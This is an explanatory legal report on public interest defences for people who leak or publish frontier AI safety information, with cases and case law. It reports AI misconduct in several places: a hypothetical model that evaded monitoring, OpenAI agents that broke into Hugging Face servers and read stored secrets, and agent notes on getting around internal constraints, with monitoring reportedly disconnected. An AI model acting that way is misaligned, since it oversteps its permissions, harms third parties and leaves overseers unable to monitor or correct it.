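# Public interest defences for reporting leaked information about frontier AI development

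## How leaked safety information exposes sources and journalists to legal claims

A public interest defence defeats a legal claim or criminal charge if the disclosure served the public enough to outweigh the secrecy it broke. Whether it protects people who leak or publish safety information about frontier AI depends on the country, the law that the company or prosecutor invokes, and often how the information got out. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, know far more about those models' faults than outsiders do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, described "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and counted whistleblower protection among the main tools against it.

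The source of a leak is the person who passes non-public information to a journalist, usually a current or former employee or contractor. The publisher is the journalist or news organisation that reports it. Four bodies of law can apply to them. Trade secret law protects information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Confidentiality law enforces promises of secrecy, chiefly the non-disclosure agreements that employees sign, and English courts also apply it to people who signed nothing. Data protection law, which matters mainly in the European Union and the United Kingdom, governs the handling of information about identifiable people. Computer misuse law makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence. Defamation law also has a public interest defence, but it concerns false statements rather than secret ones.

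### One leak in three versions

The four laws are easier to compare on a single set of facts. An engineer at a frontier AI company gives a reporter an internal test report. The tests showed that a model evaded monitoring, meaning that it got past the automated checks that watch a model's behaviour, and the company released it without a fix. No law forbade the release. The report names members of staff, quotes conversations that users had with the model, and contains a technical passage that rivals would find useful. Only the route by which the file got out varies:

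- Version A: the engineer had access to the file for work.
- Version B: the engineer had no access and used a colleague's login.
- Version C: an outside hacker broke in and posted the file online, where the reporter found it.

Data protection law applies to the names and the conversations, and the technical passage gives the company its best trade secret argument. The engineer's biggest problem, though, is that the release was lawful. Several protections cover people who expose a breach of the law, so the engineer may fall outside them even if the release was reckless.

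### The engineer takes the file

The company's easiest claim is breach of contract. An engineer who signed a non-disclosure agreement breaks it by handing over the report, and the company need not show that anything in the report had commercial value. It can dismiss the engineer, sue for damages and ask a court for an injunction against further disclosure. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) counts Christopher Wylie among the first people in the technology industry to take that risk publicly, when he revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested some 50 million Facebook profiles. Some statutes forbid retaliation against a person who makes a protected disclosure, meaning a report of wrongdoing or danger that meets the statute's conditions, but those conditions are usually stricter for reports to the press.

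The company can add a claim for misappropriation, the unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure of a trade secret, including by someone who knew or should have known of its wrongful origin. Sandeen and Mylly (2020), in *Trade Secrets and the Right to Information*, explain that American and EU law both require that the information is not generally known or readily accessible, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The technical passage probably meets these requirements. The finding that the model evaded monitoring is less likely to qualify in the United States, where the value must come from keeping the information from people who could profit by it. It is not obvious how a rival would profit from learning that someone else's model is faulty, though the company could argue that rivals save money when they learn what failed.

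The EU test is easier for the company to meet. It comes from the Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which member states had to write into their own law. According to its preamble, information has commercial value if, for example, its unlawful disclosure is likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests. A damning safety test fits that description fairly well. Companies everywhere also have a practical advantage because they can call the whole report a trade secret, and as Katyal observes of source code, nobody can check such a claim without seeing the material.

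Penalties differ by country. Under US federal trade secret law, a court can grant an injunction, award damages for the company's loss and the other side's gain, and add up to twice that amount if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious. Theft of trade secrets is also a federal crime, with up to ten years in prison for an individual. Prosecutors must prove more than a company does in a civil suit. They must show that the defendant intended to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and either intended to injure the owner or knew the offence would do so. The offence is a poor fit for an engineer who takes no money and wants a safety fault known, but not for one who leaks on the way to a job at a rival. The EU trade secrets directive covers only civil remedies.

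Copying the report also means copying the names and conversations in it. Under section 170 of the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018*, it is an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use the data. Here that is the company. According to *Computer Misuse Act* guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes most crime in England and Wales, only the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, or the Director of Public Prosecutions can start such a case, unless the Director consents to someone else doing so. The penalty is a fine.

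Computer misuse law treats version A and version B differently. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers more than hacking, as *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023) explains. The Congressional Research Service puts the maximum sentence for simple trespass at a year in prison and notes that victims, in this case the company, can also sue. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a law enforcement database for an unofficial purpose, against his department's written rules, and the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access. The engineer in version A is in much the same position. Some doubt remains because the Court did not reject every limit that rests on a contract alone, a point the digital rights group EFF criticised in *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025). Version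 B is worse for the engineer, because the Justice Department's charging policy for the Act, *9-48.000*, lists going into someone else's account as an example of conduct that prosecutors may charge.

In England, unauthorised access under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is an offence only if the engineer knew the access was unauthorised. Recklessness is not enough, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. The CPS guidance relies on a House of Lords ruling, *Allison*, under which an employee commits the offence only if the employer had clearly defined the limits of the employee's authority. Prosecutors therefore look at the employment contract, oral advice and office practice. In version A, the argument would be about what the company had told its engineers. In version B, the engineer used a colleague's login, which leaves little room to argue that they thought the access was authorised.

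### The reporter receives it

The reporter has no contract with the company to breach, so the company's lawyers will rely on what the reporter knew or should have known. In the United States, a person misappropriates a trade secret by disclosing it with reason to know that it came from someone who owed a duty of secrecy. In the EU, the test is whether the recipient knew or ought to have known that the secret came from a person who was disclosing it unlawfully. The English claim for breach of confidence likewise covers anyone who misuses information that they knew, or should have known, was confidential. A reporter who receives an internal test report from an employee will find it hard to claim ignorance. The reporter is therefore exposed to a claim even in version A, where the engineer was allowed to open the file.

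Much depends on whether the reporter asked for the document. The American definition of improper means includes "breach or inducement of a breach of a duty to maintain secrecy", so the company has a stronger case against a reporter who presses the engineer to copy the file than against one who opens an unexpected envelope. England has a criminal counterpart. The CPS's *Media* guidelines, which govern decisions to charge journalists and those who deal with them, list the offences of encouraging or assisting a crime, which carry the same penalty as the crime. A reporter who suggested using the colleague's login in version B could face the same two years as the engineer, while one who heard about it afterwards is much less likely to face that charge.

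The British data offence also covers keeping personal data after obtaining it, without the consent of the original controller, so storing a leaked file that contains such data can create a legal issue for a reporter before anything is published. At this stage the company may care more about the engineer who leaked the file than about the reporter, and may ask a court to make the reporter name the source.

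In version C there is no engineer to protect, and the hacker has committed the clearest computer offence. The reporter who downloads the file from an open page has not broken into anything. The trade secret claim is also weaker, since Sandeen and Mylly conclude that no such claim can succeed over information already available to the public at the time of the alleged misappropriation. But an hour on an obscure forum may not make the technical passage generally known, and a reporter who knows that a hacker took the file has reason to know that someone used improper means. The staff and users in the report keep their data protection rights wherever the hacker posted the file.

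### The publisher prints it

Publication ends the secrecy for good, so the company will want a court order to stop it beforehand. American courts very rarely grant such an order, called a prior restraint, because of the First Amendment. In the EU, courts can provisionally forbid the disclosure of a trade secret before trial, though they must consider the public interest and the safeguarding of fundamental rights. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression, also bears on this decision in both the EU and the UK.

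Under American trade secret law, a judge can in extraordinary circumstances order the seizure of property to stop a secret from spreading, without first hearing the person who holds it. In principle, that property could include a reporter's laptop. But the conditions are strict. The company must show, among other things, that the holder would evade an ordinary injunction and would hide or destroy the material if warned. It must also pay for the damage if the seizure turns out to be wrongful.

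After publication, the company can claim damages from the publisher. The company's loss may be large if rivals can use the technical passage. In the United States, an organisation convicted of trade secret theft also faces a fine of up to five million dollars or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater. The cost of defending a claim can alone frighten a small publisher. A suit brought mainly to silence or exhaust a critic is known as a strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP.

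Unlike the engineer and the hacker, the publisher controls what is printed. If it reports the finding that the model evaded monitoring but leaves out the technical passage, it avoids most of the trade secret claim. Removing the names and paraphrasing the users' conversations considerably reduces the data protection risk. The confidentiality claim remains after both edits because the finding itself was confidential.

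For any personal data that remain, the publisher needs the journalism exemption, which lifts some data protection duties when journalists process personal data for publication. *Apply the journalism exemption*, from the British regulator, the ICO, requires a journalistic purpose and a view to publication. The publisher must also reasonably believe that publication is in the public interest and that complying with the rule in question would be incompatible with the journalism, and be able to demonstrate both beliefs.

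### Four kinds of protection

"The public interest defence" is a loose term for four kinds of protection, which differ in who bears the burden of proof and how early a source can rely on them.

The most important statutory exception for this subject is in the European Union directive. Courts must dismiss a trade secret claim if the disclosure was an exercise of freedom of expression, or if it revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" and the person acted to protect the general public interest. Wrongdoing is broader than illegality, so the engineer could argue that the exception applies even though the release was lawful. However, the engineer could use this defence only after being sued, and the court would still have to accept it.

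With a defence, the prosecution or the company makes out its case and the defendant then has to answer it. Under section 170 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, for example, the accused has a defence if they prove that the disclosure was, in the particular circumstances, justified as being in the public interest. A person who acted for journalism, with a view to publication, need only prove that they reasonably believed it was justified. That is much easier to prove when nobody can yet say how dangerous the model is.

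Immunity from suit is the strongest protection, because a source can know about it before acting. American trade secret law grants it to an individual who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a "suspected violation of law", or who files the secret under seal in court. The engineer does not qualify, because a reporter is neither an official nor a lawyer, and because the company broke no law by releasing the model. The immunity also would not excuse the borrowed login in version B, because it does not cover unlawful access.

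Finally, a prosecutor can choose not to charge. In England this matters most for computer misuse, because the Computer Misuse Act has no express public interest defence. Under the CPS media guidelines, prosecutors ask whether the public interest served by the conduct outweighs its overall criminality. The guidelines' examples of public interest include contributing to debate about serious impropriety, significant unethical conduct and significant incompetence. A company that knowingly released a model that evaded monitoring could plausibly have shown all three. Prosecutors must also ask whether the source could have achieved the same end lawfully. Neither journalists nor their sources have special status, and under the guidelines "No prospective immunity from criminal prosecution can ever be given".

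The American equivalent for computer misuse is narrower and easier to apply. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors will not charge people merely because they later misused information that they had authority to obtain, which covers the engineer in version A. But the policy "may not be relied upon to create a right or benefit", so a defendant cannot enforce it. A later administration can also rewrite it, and it does not bind the company, which can still sue under the same Act.

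## Leaks from AI companies since 2023 and what followed them

In the best-documented leaks since 2023, AI companies have dismissed staff or answered reporters' questions, and there is little sign that they have gone to court under the laws described above. Most of these cases concern OpenAI, so they may reflect one company's habits as much as the industry's.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaking, The Information reported. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on a team that tried to keep advanced AI safe, and Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on the safety team. The Information could not establish what either had allegedly leaked.

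Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He said he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster and then sent the document to three outside researchers for feedback, which he described as normal practice at the time. By his account, when he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI had already announced a four-year horizon for its research on controlling such systems.

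Aschenbrenner also said that the document was only part of the reason for his dismissal. He had earlier written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its technology. After a security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning. He says the company told him that without this episode he would have received a warning over the document instead of being dismissed. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times, in a story that ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), that his concerns "did not lead to his separation". If Aschenbrenner's account is right, he lost his job partly for reporting to the company's own board, and not only for sharing a document with outsiders. He also turned down close to a million dollars in equity because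 he would not sign the agreement that came with it.

The next dismissals came soon after a leak to the press. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique had improved Astra, a then-unreleased OpenAI model, but had also made it reveal less of its reasoning. Developers read a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so the leak concerned safety as well as a product. The article contributed to a public argument, in which *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change.

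A month later OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Korbak was the contact for METR, the research firm that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. OpenAI accused the three of breaking its procedures and its trust, in a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI gave no specifics. In its answers to Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls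 at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, it described a pattern of violations but did not connect the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, they denied being the source of the Astra article. They wrote that they had no reason to leak the story, because it undermined their work on getting AI companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor. Korbak says that communicating with METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he did it. According to the letter, Balesni worked on those limits with people outside the company, with the knowledge of board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

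Wang's case has something in common with version B of the hypothetical leak, in which the engineer uses a colleague's login. She says OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT department failed to remove it when she asked. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. A lawyer would see a dispute about authorisation, but Wang's position is much better than the engineer's because the company itself had given her access to the inbox.

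The letter also describes former colleagues as afraid to speak. That claim obviously serves the writers' interests, but sources at OpenAI had voiced the same fear to The Washington Post two years earlier.

### What anonymous insiders told reporters

The closest real case to the hypothetical engineer's report is a July 2024 Washington Post story, in which three people said OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week to meet a May launch date. The company had sent out invitations to a launch party before the tests began. It had promised the White House that it would test its models rigorously, but the promise was voluntary, so rushing the tests broke no obvious law.

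A member of OpenAI's testing team, also speaking anonymously, defended the work. He said that a week had been enough to finish the tests and that the company had planned to launch an earlier version if they revealed anything alarming, but that the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said that it had committed to allowing more time in future. The reporting put that commitment on the public record but may not have prompted it, since staff had apparently decided before the story ran not to repeat the experience.

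The Times story about stolen secrets appeared in the same month. Early in 2023 a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and taken details of its technology from a staff discussion forum, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its AI. Executives told employees that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no customer information and was, they believed, a private individual without links to a foreign government. Two people who knew of the incident told the newspaper about it more than a year later. It is hard to point to anything that changed as a result. OpenAI had already set up a safety and security committee before the story appeared.

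A leak in February 2026 concerned a much more serious matter, OpenAI's handling of a user's violent ChatGPT conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises The Wall Street Journal's original report. In June 2025, the user described scenarios of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, but management decided against it. The activity had not met OpenAI's criteria for an imminent threat (Fortune, 2026). The company banned the account. Months later, the user became the prime suspect in a shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

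In April 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town for the failure to alert the police. Lawsuits followed that month, and more came later in the year. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the company responded to the first of them by saying it had strengthened its safeguards, and it published a description of its policy of notifying police about imminent and credible risks. The shooting and the lawsuits would have put pressure on OpenAI even without the Journal's story. The leak also revealed that staff had seen the danger and argued about it, and the apology addressed that. Data protection law matters most in this case, because the story rested on one identifiable person's conversations with a chatbot.

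Insiders played a smaller part in the Hugging Face affair, because OpenAI itself announced on 21 July 2026 that one of its agents had carried out the attack. A Reuters story, which ran in Calcalist as *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, then reported what the announcement had left out. OpenAI had realised that its agent was the intruder only after Hugging Face published an account of the attack. People familiar with the matter also described earlier notes, apparently left by an agent for later versions of itself, on how to get around OpenAI's internal constraints. One said that monitoring systems had ended up disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether any of this was linked to the break-in. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but would not identify them.

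Within weeks OpenAI had confirmed the insiders' main point, that there had been warnings. At a security conference in August, two of its staff traced the origins of the breach to tests on 7 May (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the company's technical report, which showed that the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. The insiders probably did not force the disclosure, though, because OpenAI had already told Reuters that it would eventually release a technical report.

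### Documents and files

Two other stories relied on the companies' own files, which are harder to deny than an anonymous account. In August 2025 Reuters obtained a document of more than 200 pages containing Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The story, which ran in Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, did not explain how the reporter got the document. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to produce false information as long as they labelled it untrue.

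Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages about romantic roleplay with children after Reuters sent its questions, so the rules changed before the story was published. This is the best evidence in the record that reporting can change what an AI company does, because the company itself confirmed the sequence. However, Meta's spokesman said the company had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised, and Meta declined to provide the new version.

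The day after publication, Senator Josh Hawley demanded that Meta preserve its records and produce documents for Congress (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025). The Decoder reported that Meta later blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers. The reporting on Meta, which also covered scam advertising, won a Pulitzer Prize.

The Meta leak also shows why a defence that covers only reports of illegal conduct would protect sources poorly. Evelyn Douek, who studies tech companies' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that the law on what a company's own chatbot produces was unsettled. Like the hypothetical engineer, the person who supplied the document could not have been sure that it revealed a breach of any law.

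The Anthropic exposure of March 2026 did not require an insider. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, reported that the company had left unpublished material in an unsecured data store. Two security researchers examined the files at Fortune's request, and one counted nearly 3,000 that had not appeared on the company's public pages, according to Quartz. Anthropic blamed human error in configuring an outside tool. It closed off the store after Fortune contacted it, and confirmed that it was testing a new model.

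Fortune was in a safer position than the reporter in version C of the hypothetical, who knows that a hacker took the file, because nobody had broken in and the files were open to anyone who searched for them. The case for publication varied from file to file. In a draft announcement, Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos, posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Outsiders had good reason to want to know this, since selected customers were already trying the model. Another file concerned an invitation-only retreat for chief executives, which had no obvious connection to safety. Days later, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). That code would interest rivals, but the leak contained no comparable warning for the public.

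### Who bore the consequences

None of the reports on these cases mentions a company suing a newsroom over what it published. The companies answered questions, disputed details or apologised. The only lawsuit mentioned between a publisher and an AI company is The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Employees fared worse than newsrooms, and OpenAI fired five of them.

There is only limited evidence that companies punish sources and leave publishers alone. Where the recipients of the alleged disclosures are known, they were outside researchers, not journalists. This was true of Aschenbrenner's document and, if the Journal is right, of the 2026 dismissals. The people who spoke to the Post, the Times, the Journal and Reuters stayed anonymous, and nothing public shows that any of them lost a job over it. Companies may have found some of them and dismissed them quietly,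 and OpenAI has reportedly used a version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. The public record therefore doesn't show how likely a company is to catch a press source. It does suggest that, for the hypothetical engineer, losing the job, and perhaps unvested equity, is a more immediate danger than a trade secret suit.

The record on publishers is also too thin to show that AI companies seldom sue the press, since it consists of a handful of cases, most of them involving large news organisations. Large publishers can afford lawyers, and a suit would draw attention to the leaked document and tend to confirm that it was real. A company might be more willing to sue a one-person newsletter that printed the technical passage from the engineer's report.

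### How much the reporting changed

The companies' responses depended a good deal on what the leak was about. Meta could fix its problem by deleting passages from a document. The stories about OpenAI mostly concerned its practices, such as how long it tests a model, whom it tells about a breach and when it calls the police. OpenAI responded to those stories with assurances that outsiders cannot easily check. Readers of the GPT-4o story still cannot tell whether later models got more testing time unless another insider discloses it.

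Leaks can also do damage. If Korbak, Wang and Balesni are right, the Astra article told the public something important about monitoring but also set back an attempt to protect it. They also fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to limit the access of outside auditors, who can see far more than a reporter with one document. Neither claim is easy to verify, but a court weighing the public interest in a disclosure would need to consider such harms as well as the benefits.

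The largest gap in the evidence is incidents that were never leaked. The 2023 breach stayed out of the news for more than a year and became public because two people were willing to describe it. Nobody knows how many comparable incidents had no such witnesses, or had witnesses who decided the risk was too great.

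## How courts weigh publication against secrecy: the First Amendment and Article 10

The laws that a company or prosecutor can use after a leak all restrict speech, so courts have to reconcile them with guarantees of free expression. In the United States the guarantee is the First Amendment. In Europe it is Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, including the United Kingdom and every EU member state. People who lose in the courts of those countries can bring a complaint against the country before the European Court of Human Rights. Both guarantees protect publishers better than sources, though Article 10 gives sources at private companies some protection and the First Amendment gives them almost none.

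### The intercepted call in Bartnicki

In May 1993 Gloria Bartnicki, the chief negotiator for a Pennsylvania teachers' union, called the union's local president, Anthony Kane, from her car, and they discussed the timing of a strike. Kane said that if the school board did not improve its offer, they would have to go to board members' homes and "blow off their front porches". An unknown person illegally intercepted and recorded the call. Jack Yocum, the head of a local taxpayers' group, received the tape and gave it to Frederick Williams, a radio host known on air as Fred Vopper. Williams played excerpts during a segment about the contract settlement, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia.

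In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the plaintiffs sued under a federal law that forbade anyone to disclose an intercepted call if they knew, or had reason to know, that the interception was illegal. The US Supreme Court accepted that the defendants at least had reason to know, but still ruled for them by six votes to three. American trade secret law applies much the same knowledge test to a reporter who receives a leaked document.

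Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote for the majority, relied on three facts. The defendants had played no part in the interception. They had obtained the tape lawfully, even though the person who made it had broken the law. And the call was about a matter of public concern, the pay dispute at the local schools.

The government gave two reasons for punishing disclosure. The first was that punishment would discourage eavesdropping by removing the demand for recordings. The majority answered that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it, and that it would be strange to suppress a law-abiding person's speech to deter someone else. The majority gave more weight to the second reason, privacy. Stevens acknowledged that disclosing a private conversation can intrude on privacy even more than intercepting it. But here the law punished the disclosure of truthful information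 about a public issue, and the majority held that the interest in publishing it outweighed privacy.

### What the ruling leaves open

The majority did not announce a general rule that the press may publish any truthful information. Tom Goldstein, who argued the case for Yocum, told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that a single rule was probably inappropriate because the question can arise in many ways.

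Two of the six justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, agreed with the result but qualified their support in a concurrence written by Breyer. He stressed that the broadcasters had acted lawfully up to the moment of broadcast. He also reasoned that the speakers had little legitimate interest in keeping the call private, because it contained a threat to other people's physical safety. He thought editors should not have to work out whether such a danger has passed before they publish, but he denied that the Supreme Court had created a broad public interest exception to the privacy law. The majority depended on these two votes, so a company's lawyers will argue that *Bartnicki* protects publication no further than Breyer's opinion does. Shortly after the ruling, Dorf (2001) similarly warned in *The Supreme Court's Cell Phone Decision* that the way the Court had balanced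 the interests might make the press's victory short-lived.

The most important passage for AI companies is the one on trade secrets. The majority said it did not need to decide whether the law could punish disclosure of "trade secrets or domestic gossip or other information of purely private concern", which the Media Law Resource Center (2012) reads as leaving the First Amendment's protection for such material undecided. Publishers will argue that the word "other" limits the passage to secrets of purely private concern, such as a recipe or a customer list. This seems a better reading than the one companies will offer, that all trade secrets fall outside the ruling, because the majority's whole argument depends on the public value of the speech. On the publishers' reading, the finding that a model evaded monitoring is protected, but the technical passage in the report may well not be.

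The majority in *Bartnicki* also said explicitly that the ruling does not stop the state from punishing people who break the law to obtain information.

### Orders that stop publication

A publisher can rely on a firmer rule before publication. In 1931, in *Near v. Minnesota*, the Supreme Court struck down an order that had closed a newspaper as a public nuisance. It said that only exceptional cases, such as a report of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, could justify a prior restraint. Forty years later, the government asked the courts to stop The New York Times and The Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against any prior restraint.

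The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports that the Court saw a direct link between the Pentagon Papers case and *Bartnicki*. In both, someone other than the publisher had taken the material without permission. The Pentagon Papers also show how differently the law can treat a publisher and a source. The newspapers published the documents, while the government prosecuted Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who had copied them. A judge dismissed the charges in 1973 because of government misconduct, not because the First Amendment protected Ellsberg.

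The rule applies only to orders made before publication, so a company that cannot stop an article can still sue for damages afterwards. Courts can also set the rule aside to prevent a grave danger. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred The Progressive, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on the order. A judge might also block publication of a leaked file that explained how to make a weapon with a model's help. A report that a model got past its monitors would fall far short of justifying such an order, unless it included working instructions. Trade secret owners have sometimes persuaded courts that the presumption should not apply to commercial secrets.

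### Guja, Heinisch and the European criteria

The European Court instead asks whether a restriction on speech was "necessary in a democratic society". Article 10 allows states to restrict speech only where this is so, and only for certain purposes, which include protecting the rights of others and preventing the disclosure of confidential information. In practice the Court asks whether the penalty was proportionate, so judges have to weigh the facts of each case rather than check whether the speaker meets a fixed set of conditions.

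The European Court of Human Rights first set out how to weigh publication against secrecy for a workplace leak in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, head of the press department at Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office, lost his job for releasing two documents that showed a senior politician interfering in criminal proceedings. The Court found a violation of Article 10. It said that an employee should normally go to a superior or another competent authority first, and to the public only as a last resort, and it listed other factors for courts to weigh. According to the Court's factsheet *Whistleblowers and freedom to impart and to receive information* (2024), Moldova dismissed Guja again ten days after reinstating him, and the Court found a second violation in 2018.

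*Heinisch v. Germany* (2011) extended the test to ordinary employment contracts. A geriatric nurse filed a criminal complaint alleging poor care at the company where she worked, and the company dismissed her without notice. The Court held that the public's interest in learning about failures in elderly care outweighed the company's interest in its reputation. The alleged failures included staff shortages, so the case helps anyone who reports a danger rather than a crime. But the company was state-owned, and the nurse went to prosecutors rather than a newspaper.

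### Halet v. Luxembourg

Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Luxembourg. PwC was a private company, whereas the Court had developed its criteria in cases about public authorities and state-owned companies. Another employee, whom the judgment calls A.D., had already given a French television journalist, E.P., copies of some 45,000 pages, including lawful tax agreements between Luxembourg's authorities and multinational companies. After a programme about the agreements, Halet contacted E.P. and handed over sixteen more documents, fourteen of them tax returns. The story became known as LuxLeaks.

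PwC identified Halet through an internal investigation. It dismissed him and obtained his consent to register a ten-million-euro mortgage on his assets, although it limited its claim to one euro. A Luxembourg court convicted him of theft, breach of professional secrecy and other offences and gave him a nine-month suspended sentence and a 1,000-euro fine. The appeal court kept only the fine. It accepted that A.D. deserved protection as a whistleblower for giving E.P. the files, but decided that Halet's documents had added nothing essential, new and previously unknown. In 2021 a smaller panel of Strasbourg judges found no violation.

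The Grand Chamber, the seventeen-judge panel that hears the Court's most important cases, disagreed by twelve votes to five. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), it restated the test from *Guja* as six criteria, which courts should assess together and in no fixed order:

- the channel: employees should normally report internally first, but they may go outside if internal reporting is unreliable, exposes them to retaliation or concerns the essence of the employer's business;
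- authenticity: they must check, as far as they can, that the information is accurate, though an honest mistake after proper checks does not cost them protection;
- good faith: they should not act for money, out of a personal grievance or for another ulterior motive;
- the public interest in the information;
- the detriment: all the harm that the disclosure caused, to the employer, to other people and to public interests such as professional secrecy;
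- the severity of the sanction, including its effect on others who might speak.

The Court reasoned that Halet could not usefully have complained to his superiors. The tax practices were legal and part of the firm's normal business, so there was no wrong for a manager to correct. In such a case, an employee may go directly to an external channel, including the media where necessary.

The Court ranked three categories of public interest information by how strongly they support disclosure: unlawful acts, then acts that are lawful but reprehensible, and last, information that sparks a debate about whether there is any harm to the public interest. The Court worded the last category in terms of public authorities, but added that information of public interest may "in certain cases" concern companies. Further documents can still serve the public interest after a debate has begun, because it may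 take several warnings before anyone acts.

The Court then weighed the interests itself. Against disclosure, it counted the harm to PwC's reputation and to its clients, the theft of data and the breach of professional secrecy. It noted, however, that the Luxembourg court had never explained how serious PwC's loss was, and that no lasting damage seemed to have occurred. It concluded that the public interest outweighed these harms because the tax returns, which ordinary taxpayers can understand, contributed to a debate about how multinationals pay tax. The Court found the fine disproportionate and awarded Halet 15,000 euros for non-pecuniary damage and 40,000 for costs.

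Four of the dissenting judges criticised the third category in a joint opinion. They wrote that "anything can fall into this category", even a leader's health, and that neither sources nor prosecutors could tell in advance what the law allowed. They also thought the category unnecessary, because they placed Halet's information in the second. Their objection is serious for anyone deciding whether to leak, because a test that weighs six factors after the event gives a source a good argument but little certainty. From the other side, Verfassungsblog's *New Wine in Old Bottles* (2023) argued that the judgment still fell short for whistleblowers.

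### Rulings since Halet

*Whistle-blowing* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights' summary of the field, updated in February, lists only two private-sector cases in which the Court found that whistleblowing was at issue: *Halet* and *Hrachya Harutyunyan v. Armenia* (2024). Harutyunyan had just left an electricity company when he answered its call for confidential reports of misconduct and accused a former colleague of corruption. The colleague obtained the report and sued for defamation, and the damages led to the seizure of Harutyunyan's flat and car. The Court found a violation because the Armenian courts had treated the case as an ordinary defamation dispute. The ruling confirms that the criteria cover former employees, but it offers little guidance on leaks to journalists because Harutyunyan had used the company's own channel.

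The case closest to an AI safety leak is *Aghajanyan v. Armenia* (2024), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. A private chemical factory dismissed a senior researcher without notice after he told a newspaper about dangers at the plant. His contract prohibited the publication of trade secrets. According to the legal database Lexploria, he had filed three internal reports on the handling of chemical waste in February and March 2010 before giving the interview that April. The Court ruled for him because the Armenian courts had not given relevant and sufficient reasons for upholding the dismissal.

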